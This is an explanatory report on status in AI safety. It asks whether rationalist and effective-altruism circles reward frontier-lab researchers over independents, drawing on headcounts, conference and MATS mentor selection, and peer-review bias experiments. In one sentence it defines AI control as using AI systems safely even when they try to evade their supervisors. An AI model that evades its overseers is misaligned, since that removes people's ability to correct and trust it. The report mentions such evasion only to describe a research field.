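# Status and lab affiliation in AI safety: how the rationalist and effective altruism communities reward lab researchers and independents

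## Lab researchers, independent researchers and how standing is conferred

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It takes in technical research as well as policy work. Two overlapping communities took the subject up long before most computer scientists did. The rationalist community gathers around an online forum, LessWrong, whose members want to reason better and to hold true beliefs, in the terms of LessWrong's *FAQ*. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and working lives. It started with causes like malaria nets and now ranks AI among its top concerns. Its donors pay for much of the safety work that goes on outside companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article of late 2025. (Transformer's own main funder is the best known of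 those donors, Coefficient Giving, until recently Open Philanthropy.)

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An independent researcher is anyone who does safety work outside those companies. Some work alone on grants, some hold university posts, and others are on the staff of nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research, or METR, which evaluates frontier models. A METR employee with a salary and colleagues is in a very different situation from someone living from one grant to the next, so it matters which of them a complaint is about.

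A former insider is someone who worked at a frontier lab and left. Jacob Coxon became one in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is both a former insider and an independent researcher. Comparing people only by their current employer puts Hilton in the same group as those who never had a lab job.

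### Where safety researchers have worked

In the 2000s the field consisted of a few small organisations and some blogs, so standing is unlikely to have depended on an employer's name. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his online writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the risk from AI, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Academics mostly kept away. David Krueger, who now teaches at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

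DeepMind, founded in 2010, gradually changed that because it could offer people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values. OpenAI and a new centre at UC Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell followed around 2016. Frontier language models then became too expensive for universities to train. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train one, but by 2025 it took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety researchers moved to the companies with such models, or to new nonprofits that could work faster than a university department. Anthropic and Redwood Research were founded in 2021, and METR in 2023. In 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and MIRI turned from technical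 research to advocacy.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest public count of the field, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. His figure for 2022 was 400. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each. His figures for the early years are even less reliable, because his model assumes that each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. The model gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time would have said 30 at most.

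McAleese lists 40 technical AI safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about one in seven of the technical field. The largest entry is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50. Readers thought the lab figures were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gives a much higher count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026). She reports that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, a figure that Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reproduces. How she counted is unclear, and her total may include jobs that McAleese would leave out, such as dealing with abusive users. If her figure replaces his lab entries, the labs' share of the whole field rises from about a tenth to a little over a quarter. By either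 count, the labs are major employers of safety researchers but don't employ most of them.

Researchers who work alone on grants hardly appear in these sources, because a list of organisations omits anyone who doesn't belong to one. Only two entries in McAleese's technical table are single named individuals.

### What standing is

Status is a person's standing in a community, and it shows in whom others listen to, invite, fund and hire. It is easily confused with fame, power, pay and deserved credibility. Fame is only being known, and a community can stop listening to someone it knows well. Power is the ability to make things happen or stop them, and a junior grantmaker may have a good deal of it without being regarded as an authority. Pay differs enormously between employers (the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary, by Transformer's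 figures), but forum readers can't see what a researcher earns. Status is the weight a person's word actually carries, which may differ from their deserved credibility, the weight it ought to carry on a question given what they know and how well they have done before.

Lab engineers who are very well paid but unknown outside their company illustrate these differences. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described two kinds of safety job at the labs. One is research, and the other is building the results into production systems without making the model worse at other tasks. The companies fill the second kind largely with engineers they already employ. An engineer in such a post has some power over how a widely used model behaves, and deserves to be believed about which safety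 measures survive in a real product. But the same engineer has no status among rationalists and effective altruists, because they can't invite or consult someone they have never heard of.

Suppose the engineer mentions the company's name at a party in Berkeley. If people become more interested, and would not have for an equally good engineer from a nonprofit, then the engineer has gained standing from the employer's name before anyone has seen the work. The case is hard because the engineer's record gives them no standing, but they may be able to get a fair amount by saying where they work.

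### Who decides

Parties aside, standing comes through a handful of channels, and in each of them it is possible to say who does the choosing.

EA Global is the main conference series in effective altruism. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the Centre's team chooses the content and handles admissions, while community members organise the related EAGx events. Isobel, who was programming the talks around 2023, explained her method in a comment under *Decentralising EA*, a forum post proposing that would-be speakers send in blinded applications. She relied most on calls with trusted advisers, such as grantmakers with an overview of their field, and less on an advisory board of 30 people, her own reading, and a form on which anyone could suggest a speaker, including themselves. She said she chose speakers for their expertise, not their social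 status, though expertise often goes with being a senior or respected member of the community, and that she favoured people who had not spoken before.

That is a reasonable answer, but her method favours people a trusted adviser already knows. When the EAGx conference in New York took open applications, a contractor working on it estimated that the team would not have thought to ask about 30% of the applicants. Jordan, who later joined the Centre as content coordinator, asked forum readers directly what to programme.

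Podcast makers choose their guests. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, says it invites podcast guests from a wide range of career paths, including academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, complains in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that such outlets favour researchers and academics over people who found organisations. Kidd is a founder himself and declares the interest.

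On the forums, readers confer standing by voting. Each user has a karma score based on other users' votes, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out for LessWrong, a "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 9 from a user with 10,000 karma, and 16 at most. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same scale. An employer's name has no formal weight in this system, though it may influence readers. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, applicants must first earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

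Mentoring posts matter because mentors strongly influence who enters the field. MATS has put 446 fellows through its programme in four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors. To assess them, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and ended up with 12 who were available, drawn from nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The advisers included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research. They scored applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those at 7 or above, and took some between 5 and 7 for variety. It also accepted one applicant after it had expected to close the list, because that person "was very prominent in the field".

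Grantmakers' funding decisions determine whether a researcher working alone will have any work to judge. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Other funders are smaller and sometimes less transparent. A commenter on MATS's account of its mentor selection said that only a minority of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant recommenders had made their names public.

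Hiring managers rely mostly on other people's word when choosing candidates. Senior researchers who can supervise are scarce, so organisations feel they cannot risk a bad hire. MATS's interviewees put more trust in having worked with a candidate, or in the endorsement of a colleague they respect, than in credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to professors' letters, and one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant. John Teichman, who did the interviews, presents the findings as impressions, not as a survey, but other testimony is consistent with them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team of his own, told Transformer that with a stranger "I have to vet you", whereas he can simply message someone he already knows.

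This kind of private consultation is the least visible channel. Nobody applies for it, and whoever has the question decides whom to ask. Several of the other channels also involve it, and Isobel's calls and MATS's scoresheets are both examples. It helps to be in the same places as the people who decide. Kidd thinks that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 he would have struggled to make the connections that let MATS grow, and he names shared offices where grantmakers and "AI safety tastemakers" spend their time. Some people also decide in more than one channel. Kidd runs MATS, hands out grants through the funding platform Manifund and advises five other organisations.

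Lab employees hold some of these positions, but the conference team, the podcast, the training programme and the big funder are all outside the labs, as are many of the forum readers. If a lab's name does earn a person extra standing, people outside the labs confer a good part of it.

### The claim in dispute

Some members of both communities say that a status gap favours the labs. They claim that when two people's safety work is about equally good, the one who works or has worked at a frontier lab gets more respect, attention and invitations. This is difficult to establish mainly because the work has to be of equal quality. A conference programme full of Anthropic staff would not show such a gap if Anthropic staff had the best results to present that year. The claim also covers former lab staff, who may keep the benefit after they leave.

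The gap between lab researchers and independents is at most a tendency, since some people with high standing have no lab job. Kidd's list of successful founders in research-heavy roles includes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of METR, though Barnes came to METR from a frontier lab. Kidd complains about a different gap, in which researchers and prolific writers have higher standing than people who build organisations. A lab researcher could benefit from both gaps, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell how much each contributed.

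Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers at the three leading companies did a great deal to advance capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI models more powerful. Whether he is right is a separate question from whether the two communities are too impressed by a well-known employer and give lab researchers more credit than the quality of their work deserves. One of Kidd's commenters called industry machine-learning jobs "among the most prestigious and most highly paid roles in the world" and also centrally responsible for the danger. The commenter meant prestige in the wider world, and a job with that prestige can still count against a person among people who think the labs should not be building these systems.

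## What the evidence shows about respect and speaking invitations

Most of the direct evidence that the two communities look up to lab staff consists of remarks people made on forums while discussing something else. One of the plainest dates from August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. A newcomer to the EA Forum asked why effective altruists were so friendly with companies whose work they thought might be disastrous. Effective altruist organisations were helping OpenAI and DeepMind to recruit, the newcomer wrote, and many effective altruists had worked there, and "if anything they're looked upon more favorably for doing so". (The date follows from a mention of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 as just released. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that it had gone public on the first Friday of that month.)

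The newcomer admitted to being "pretty ignorant" about AI risk and to relying almost entirely on friends in the movement for views on it. Such a person may well learn whom their friends admire, but can't tell whether those people do better work than anyone else. The remark also covered people in every kind of job at the two companies, including those who make the models more powerful. Two readers replied to that passage, both about the recruiting. One thought the 80,000 Hours job board had by then narrowed its listings to safety and security roles, and the other had staffed DeepMind's stall at the last two EA Globals and promoted alignment jobs there. A third reader judged jobs more by role than by employer, and wanted capabilities work at a top lab put on a list of unethical careers but called safety posts at the same labs "highly useful".

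Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (January 2025) is a fuller statement, written when he was about to join a frontier lab's safety team. He calls a lab job "arguably even more prestigious and high status now than it used to be" and writes that former employees' opinions "are respected by a wide range of people". His examples are an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a Senate committee and former employees who find it easy to raise venture capital. But most senators and investors are not rationalists or effective altruists, and Chughtai guesses that the rush for lab jobs is greater "outside of our bubble" than inside it. His account is decent evidence of the labs' prestige in the wider world, even allowing for his having just accepted an offer from one, but weaker evidence of what his own community thinks.

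A commenter on the post, apparently Ryan Carey, thought the main reason for working at a lab was the non-altruistic one that it "offers more money and status than working elsewhere". Chughtai replied that he had covered both. Critics of the labs make similar arguments. One suggested on LessWrong that people want to believe ordinary methods will solve alignment because this lets them take "fun, high-pay, high-status jobs" without guilt. An opponent replied that people had made the same accusation against theorists, whose opposite belief gets them fun nonprofit research jobs.

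Another commenter on Chughtai's post thought the incentive ran the other way. This person wanted safety-minded people to take lab jobs whenever they could, and suspected that most arguments against doing so were "colored by a tendency to want to impress the in-group", meaning rationalists worried about extinction. On that view, a rationalist gains respect by staying out of the labs. This is compatible with Carey's remark if Carey was thinking of the world's opinion and the second commenter was thinking of the forum's.

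In 2018 a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, listed ways to be "cool in EA": keep up with the movement's current consensus, work on whatever is newest, and have some philosophical or technical skill. They also thought the movement valued researchers above people who run operations or earn money to give away. The list doesn't mention employers, and someone doing technical AI research would meet most of its conditions equally well at a lab or a nonprofit.

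Several people writing for different purposes took it for granted that lab jobs carry status, which is some evidence that they do. But none of them compared a lab researcher with an independent researcher whose work was about equally good, as the claim of a status gap would require.

### Counts of speakers and mentors

There appears to be no published count of EA Global speakers by employer. The Centre for Effective Altruism has run 24 of these conferences since 2015, but its published figures are about the audience. It reports more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, an average satisfaction of 8.6 out of 10, and over 155,000 "meaningful connections". Similarly, 80,000 Hours says its podcast guests come from a wide range of career paths but gives no numbers.

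Some conference organisers print affiliations beside speakers' names. The speakers at the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* included Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, David Elson of Google DeepMind and Alex Beutel of OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio of the nonprofit LawZero and Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University. We would learn little about rationalists and effective altruists by counting the affiliations on this list, because the workshop is for machine-learning researchers from industry, academia and government.

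MATS, a training programme, publishes more than most about its mentors. Its *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, and its *Summer 2026* lists 100. MATS breaks these numbers down by research subject, not by employer. Its review of winter 2023–24 names 23 mentors without saying where they worked, and lists six questions MATS asked about each candidate, none of them about the candidate's employer. One question is what trusted experts think of the candidate, and a well-known employer could influence the answer. Another is what the candidate would do without MATS's support. MATS explained that it might add little for a mentor who could already draw on an academic talent pipeline or a hiring operation. Frontier labs have large hiring operations, so this question probably favours people outside them.

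MATS named ten of the twelve advisers who rated prospective mentors for the winter of 2024–25, and two of those ten, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, worked at frontier labs. This is the closest thing to a usable count, but it is weak evidence because MATS wanted a spread of fields and the ten are those who had time and didn't mind being named. At least one community member was not impressed by lab affiliation alone. This reader of the announcement, who was trying to judge whether the advisers were any good, objected that "having worked at a scaling lab" (another term for a frontier lab) was not informative, and asked for names instead.

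### How to read a count

Suppose somebody did go through a conference's programme and found that 40 of the 100 speakers came from frontier labs, which employ 30% of the field (these numbers are illustrative). Outsiders would have more of the speaking slots, but there are also many more outsiders. Dividing each group's share of the speakers by its share of the field allows a fair comparison. The result is 40/30, or 1.33, for the labs and 60/70, or 0.86, for everyone else. The ratio between them is 1.56, so a lab researcher would be about 1.6 times as likely to speak as an outsider.

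The answer depends heavily on the labs' share of the field, which is about a tenth on McAleese's figures and a little over a quarter on Olson's. If the share were 10%, the same 40 lab speakers would mean that a lab researcher was six times as likely to speak. The ratio of 1.6 is also uncertain because there are only 100 speakers. If they are treated as a random sample of the people the organisers tend to pick, the margin of error runs from about 1.0 to 2.3. Narrowing that range would take several years of programmes.

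Even a precise ratio would not establish a status gap, because lab researchers may differ from outsiders in ways that properly affect who gets a speaking slot, most obviously in seniority. In another invented example, the field has 1,000 people and the organisers ignore where anyone works. They invite one in five senior researchers and one in 25 junior researchers.

| Group | People | Chance of an invitation | Speakers |
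|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, at a frontier lab | 175 | 1 in 5 | 35 |
| Junior, at a frontier lab | 125 | 1 in 25 | 5 |
| Senior, elsewhere | 200 | 1 in 5 | 40 |
| Junior, elsewhere | 500 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

The labs again employ 30% of the field and supply 40 of the 100 speakers. The ratio is still 1.56, but only because a larger proportion of lab researchers are senior. At the same level of seniority, lab researchers and others are equally likely to be speakers.

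Topic can have the same effect. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS accepted 11 of 18 mentor applicants in oversight and control, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may not be trustworthy. It accepted 7 of 24 in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The difference was partly deliberate. After the previous winter, when 52% of the fellows' final presentations involved interpretability, MATS had said that it wanted less of it. If 20 people applied from labs, 15 in oversight and 5 in interpretability, and 20 applied from elsewhere with the proportions reversed, MATS's acceptance rates would admit about 53% of the lab group and about 37% of the others, even if nobody looked at where applicants worked.

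Output is the hardest thing to hold equal. The natural measure is published papers, but Chughtai warns that publishing from inside a lab is difficult, and one of his readers adds that labs sometimes forbid it. A lab researcher may therefore have done more than an outsider with the same number of papers. Citations may overstate a lab researcher's output, because a famous employer may attract them. Adjusting for citations would then hide part of the effect of affiliation. Experiments that show reviewers the same paper with and without the authors' names avoid both problems.

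A ratio of 1 would not settle the matter either. Chughtai notes that lab employees may be limited in what they can say publicly about safety or when powerful AI will arrive. If they decline invitations more often than outsiders, the programme will include fewer of them than the organisers wanted. The best data would be the organisers' lists of everyone they invited, but those are private.

The result also depends on whether one counts mentors or fellows at MATS. Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 fellows, while some mentors take one. In the winter of 2024–25, interpretability researchers were 18% of the mentors but had 23% of the fellows, while governance researchers were 16% of the mentors and had 10% of the fellows. Counts of conference speakers have the same problem if they treat keynotes and panel appearances as equal.

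### Independents with high standing

Several of the best-known members of these communities work outside the labs, so a lab job is not necessary for standing. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent his career at MIRI, a nonprofit. In a poll of fellows in MATS's summer 2025 programme, many of whom hope to be hired by a lab, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered his new book. John Wentworth has worked largely alone on grants. Chughtai, in setting out the case against the job he had just accepted, referred readers to Wentworth's charge that lab researchers study the problems that are easy to study and neglect the hard ones. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI with the support of a nonprofit, is listed individually in McAleese's table, where most of the other entries are organisations or research groups.

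Staff at newer organisations outside the labs are better evidence for this, because they earned their standing after labs already existed. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their supervisors, and the labs then adopted it. Chughtai thinks that most of the promising lines of safety research started outside the labs in this way. He also credits METR and Apollo Research with significantly shaping the public discussion of AI risk. He was about to join a lab at the time, so he had no obvious reason to flatter its critics and outside examiners.

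Some lab employees also have very little standing, including engineers who build safety measures into products and most junior researchers. Junior researchers lack standing because, by Chughtai's account, anyone who isn't senior should expect to spend their time speeding up a project that someone else began, and the credit tends to go to whoever leads it. Anthropic's interpretability team generally doesn't discuss its unpublished work, so for long periods outsiders can't admire that work. For those who work on capabilities, the employer's name may bring disapproval.

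All these cases show that people outside the labs can earn respect, which hardly anyone disputes, but they are compatible with a status gap. Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Byrnes are also among the more successful researchers outside the labs. An equally good researcher whom nobody noticed would not be cited as a counterexample, and we can't tell how much more attention Wentworth would have received for the same ideas if he had published them from DeepMind.

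The examples are more useful for suggesting where a gap is likely to be. Readers could judge each of these people by something other than their employer, usually years of public writing or a research programme with results, which a 24-year-old is unlikely to have. Chughtai remarks in passing that a lab job makes an early-career researcher more legible, meaning that outsiders can more easily tell whether the person is good. If he is right, the advantage should be largest for people at the start of their careers and could disappear among the well known. Most conference speakers are established, so counting them might show no gap even if newcomers face a large one.

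### Labs or well-known organisations

Redwood and METR employees also work for well-known organisations. The communities may respect people from organisations they have heard of, and frontier labs may simply be the most famous of these.

MATS's advertising fits this reading fairly well. When it invited EA Forum readers to apply for the autumn of 2026, MATS promised mentors from "Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood, AI Futures Project, and more". The three labs come first, which suggests that MATS expected their names to attract the most applicants, but the other two are small nonprofits. For the summer programme, MATS named Anthropic's Alignment Science team alongside the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and LawZero, so four of the five were not labs. Both lists use the names of organisations to attract applicants, and those names could impress someone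 who knew none of the mentors personally.

Comparing labs with everyone else can't show whether the communities favour labs or names they know. To see why, we can return to the 100 speakers, still with invented numbers, and split the outsiders into two groups. Labs have 30% of the field and 40 speakers. A handful of well-known nonprofits have 20% of the field and also 40 speakers, and everyone else, half the field, has 20. Lab researchers are still about 1.6 times as likely to speak as outsiders taken together. But people at the well-known nonprofits are one and a half times as likely to speak as lab staff, while the unaffiliated and the staff of obscure groups are less than a third as likely. In this example the communities favour names they know, though the first ratio alone would suggest that they favour labs.

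Tracking people as they change jobs would help to separate the two explanations. If a researcher who leaves METR for Anthropic gets many more invitations in the next year, while doing much the same work, that would suggest that working at a lab in particular brings invitations. If the larger increase comes when someone who has been living on grants joins METR, that would suggest that any recognised employer has this effect. Nobody seems to have done this research. On current evidence, the second explanation is at least as plausible as the first. If it is right, complaints about the labs are partly about the disadvantages of working independently.

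### The unglamorous work

Some effective altruists think the complaint misrepresents them. In an EA Forum exchange that began with the charge that the movement's safety work is "a talent program for Anthropic", one commenter admitted to being annoyed when people chose the "status/pay/comfort" of a lab over projects that would do more good, but said that in their experience effective altruists also do far more than their share of the scrappy, unglamorous jobs. The commenter estimated that effective altruists usually make up under 25% of the labs' trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of the companies' products, but had made up over 80% of the people on the scrappiest safety projects the commenter had worked on.

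These are the impressions of one person who has done some of the work. They are good evidence that many people in the movement will take a job without prestige, but they can't show where most members end up, because the teams differ so much in size. With invented team sizes, a 200-person trust and safety team that is 20% effective altruists has 40 of them, while a five-person project that is 80% effective altruists has four. The other person in the exchange agreed that there was plenty of useful technical work elsewhere, but said that in practice "working at a frontier lab is the attractor", and worried about what happens to the movement's culture when its most talented people mostly work there.

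People in a community can take on unglamorous work without being respected for it, while the speaking slots and attention go to others. The 2018 complaint that effective altruists value researchers above people who run operations was about this problem, and it applied to nonprofit staff as much as to lab staff.

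## Employer names as evidence of ability

It may be reasonable to pay more attention to people from well-known employers. A frontier lab can choose among many capable applicants, so having held a research job at one is evidence of ability that an observer lacks about a stranger. An affiliation signal is what an observer infers about a person's ability or knowledge from their employer's name. This report considers ability first because knowledge available only inside a lab raises separate questions.

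In about early 2023, two commenters on an EA Forum critique of Redwood Research treated work at OpenAI as evidence of ability. The critics had written that Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher, who had spent four years at OpenAI, had about as much experience as someone fresh from a PhD. One commenter disagreed, calling a PhD "only an OK proxy" for skill and saying they would respect four years at a top lab, straight after a first degree, notably more than a new doctorate. An engineer who had a PhD and had interviewed many job candidates agreed completely. The engineer thought OpenAI was perhaps the most accomplished lab in the world, and small enough that most people there must be contributing a lot.

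The first commenter replied that the engineer was "way overrating OpenAI", because more than half of the first authors on its 2020 language model, GPT-3, were among Anthropic's founders and early staff. A company can keep its reputation for some time after the people who earned it have left. The point about size is also weaker now that the labs employ thousands of people, because nobody can assume that a particular employee contributes a lot.

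What a lab job shows about someone also depends on which abilities the labs select for. The commenter who valued lab experience so highly added that a lot of standard machine-learning experience isn't much help in interpretability and can teach people bad research taste. So a lab job may be strong evidence that someone can run large experiments, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which safety problems are worth working on. Independent researchers are a mixed group. Some applied to labs and were rejected, while others never applied. Anyone who turned down an offer on principle passed the same tests as those who accepted, but has no employer's name to show for it.

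Some people who hire in these communities put little trust in pedigree. In an EA Forum debate about elitism, someone who had helped screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, said they had noticed no link between attending a famous university and doing well on the nonprofit's test tasks. A colleague was surprised and asked for the analysis, but the organisation hadn't collected the data. Another participant thought elite names were most useful for judging applicants to entry-level jobs, who have had little time to prove themselves in other ways.

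### Weighing the name against the work

That last remark can be made exact. Suppose an observer knows the average quality of researchers with a certain kind of employer, and has also looked at a piece of work by one of them. A standard way to combine the two is

estimated quality = (1 − w) × group average + w × observed quality of the work

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it rises as the observer examines the work more closely. It is small for someone who has skimmed an abstract and close to 1 for someone who has checked the proofs or rerun the experiments.

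Suppose lab researchers average 1 and independents average 0 on some arbitrary scale, and one person from each group produces work with an observed quality of 2. At w = 0.25, the estimate for the lab researcher is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25.

| How closely the observer has looked | Lab researcher | Independent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look (w = 0.25) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A careful reading (w = 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

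The gap equals (1 − w) times the difference between the group averages, however good the work is. Careful reading raises w, so it should remove most of the gap. If observers read both pieces at w = 0.8 and still rated the lab researcher 0.75 higher, that would be justified only if the group averages differed by 3.75 instead of 1. A large gap after careful reading must have another cause. The observers may greatly overrate labs, defer to them, or hope to work at one, or the lab's name may have affected how they read the work.

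The formula also assumes that the employer's name adds information beyond what the work shows. If a lab hired someone because of a particular paper, a reader who has studied that paper already has the lab's evidence and would count it twice by raising their estimate of the person's ability again because of the job.

An observer who reasons correctly will still be unfair to some people. The independent in the example did work that looked just as good but received less credit at every value of w below 1. The result is a status gap, even though nobody has reasoned badly and the estimates are correct on average.

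### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists get too little for comparable ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) retells one of his examples, about the physicist and Nobel laureate Lord Rayleigh. A committee received a manuscript of Rayleigh's without his name on it and rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members found out who had written it, they decided that it had merit.

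Merton was also interested in how small differences grow. Early recognition brings invitations, money and good students, and these bring more recognition. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of being asked to speak each year, and each past invitation adds 10 percentage points. Two researchers are equally good, but one starts with an invitation received because of a well-known employer. After five years, that researcher will have had 2.8 invitations on average and the other 1.2, so the lead will have grown from 1 to 1.6. It grows this much because organisers keep counting old invitations. If an invitation raised a speaker's chances only in the following year, the lead would grow to only about 1.1.

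Early advantage can also improve people's work. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) separates two ways status can help a scientist. Other people may think more highly of the same work, or the scientist may attract resources and then do better work. The second is a problem for anyone who defends affiliation as a signal of ability by pointing to lab researchers' better records. Those records may be better because the researchers were hired, and observers would then have partly created the difference in group averages that they believe in.

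When places are limited, the gap in status between people who are selected and people who aren't is larger than the gap in talent. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton used the phrase "41st chair" for the people it left out who were as good as those it elected. Most employers also turn away people as good as those they hire. A candidate who just missed a job at Anthropic is probably about as good as the one who just got it, but only the one who was hired can put the company's name on a conference badge.

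### Experiments with affiliations

The experiment closest to the question about labs took place at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers into two halves, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. They assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each half, then tested whether the reviewers who saw names were more favorable to some papers than the blinded scores would predict.

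Reviewers who saw authors' names favoured papers from well-known companies and universities. The odds of a favourable score were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, 1.63 times as high if an author was famous, and 1.58 times as high if an author came from a top-50 university. A paper that otherwise had a 20% chance of a favourable score would have about a 34% chance if an author worked at one of those companies. These reviewers were also somewhat more inclined to volunteer for papers from top companies and universities, before reading them. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google themselves, and they and Zhang recommended that the conference hide authors' names in future.

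The figure of 2.10 is a rough estimate. Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality using the blinded reviewers' scores, but two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from Google really were better, the scores would miss some of the difference, which would then look like an effect of the name. Statisticians later showed that measurement error can cause the test to produce a finding of bias where there is none. The figure could also be too low, because even the unblinded reviewers received PDFs without names and may have thought about affiliation less than usual.

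That weak agreement also gives a rough value for w. If each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, the correlation between two reviewers equals the weight a single review should get. One conscientious peer review then gives a w of only about 0.38, and it would take six or seven to reach 0.8. With group averages of 1 and 0, a gap of 0.62 would be justified after one review. Reading a paper carefully is therefore a weaker defence against the influence of a name than it seems, and a reader who still gives some weight to the employer afterwards may be reasoning correctly.

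An older and more notorious study appears to show a much larger effect. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them, under false names and invented institutions like the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers spotted three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under prestigious names for comparison, and peer review is erratic enough to reject many good papers anyway. When the machine-learning conference NIPS sent some submissions to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

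The best reason to doubt that an institution's name has much effect on its own is an experiment by Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author came from a high-status or a lower-status university and country. They found only weak evidence that either made a difference. An abstract leaves a reader with a lot of uncertainty, so by the formula the university's name should have mattered more than in a full review. Perhaps universities differ less in the quality of their abstracts than people suppose, or status influences raters with nothing at stake less than it influences tired, overworked reviewers. Either way, it would be rash to assume that every famous employer has the effect that Google's name seemed to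 have in 2017.

### Experiments with famous people

The most dramatic result concerns personal fame. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and his co-author Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

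| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua (unknown) | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 59% |

These figures come from 313 reports by people who had agreed to review before they saw any name, so they can't be explained by Smith's admirers volunteering. The paper wasn't online, so nobody could look up who wrote it. Because Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, the experiment measured only the effect of personal fame, not the effect of working somewhere like Anthropic.

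Some of the difference could be sensible inference, because a Nobel laureate's papers are probably much better than average and a single reading is an uncertain guide to quality. But Huber and colleagues also asked the reviewers about particular features of the paper, and those who saw Smith's name gave higher marks even for its organisation and for whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can judge these by looking at the page, so w should be close to 1 and the name should hardly matter. The name seems to have changed what reviewers thought they saw. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and the formula doesn't account for it, because it treats the observed quality of the work as independent of the name.

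The penalty for being unknown was less robust than the bonus for being famous. In another part of the experiment, reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and accepted judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. The difference between his results and those of the anonymous paper was then no longer statistically significant. An unknown writer on a forum may benefit in a similar way if the few people who open the post are those inclined to like it.

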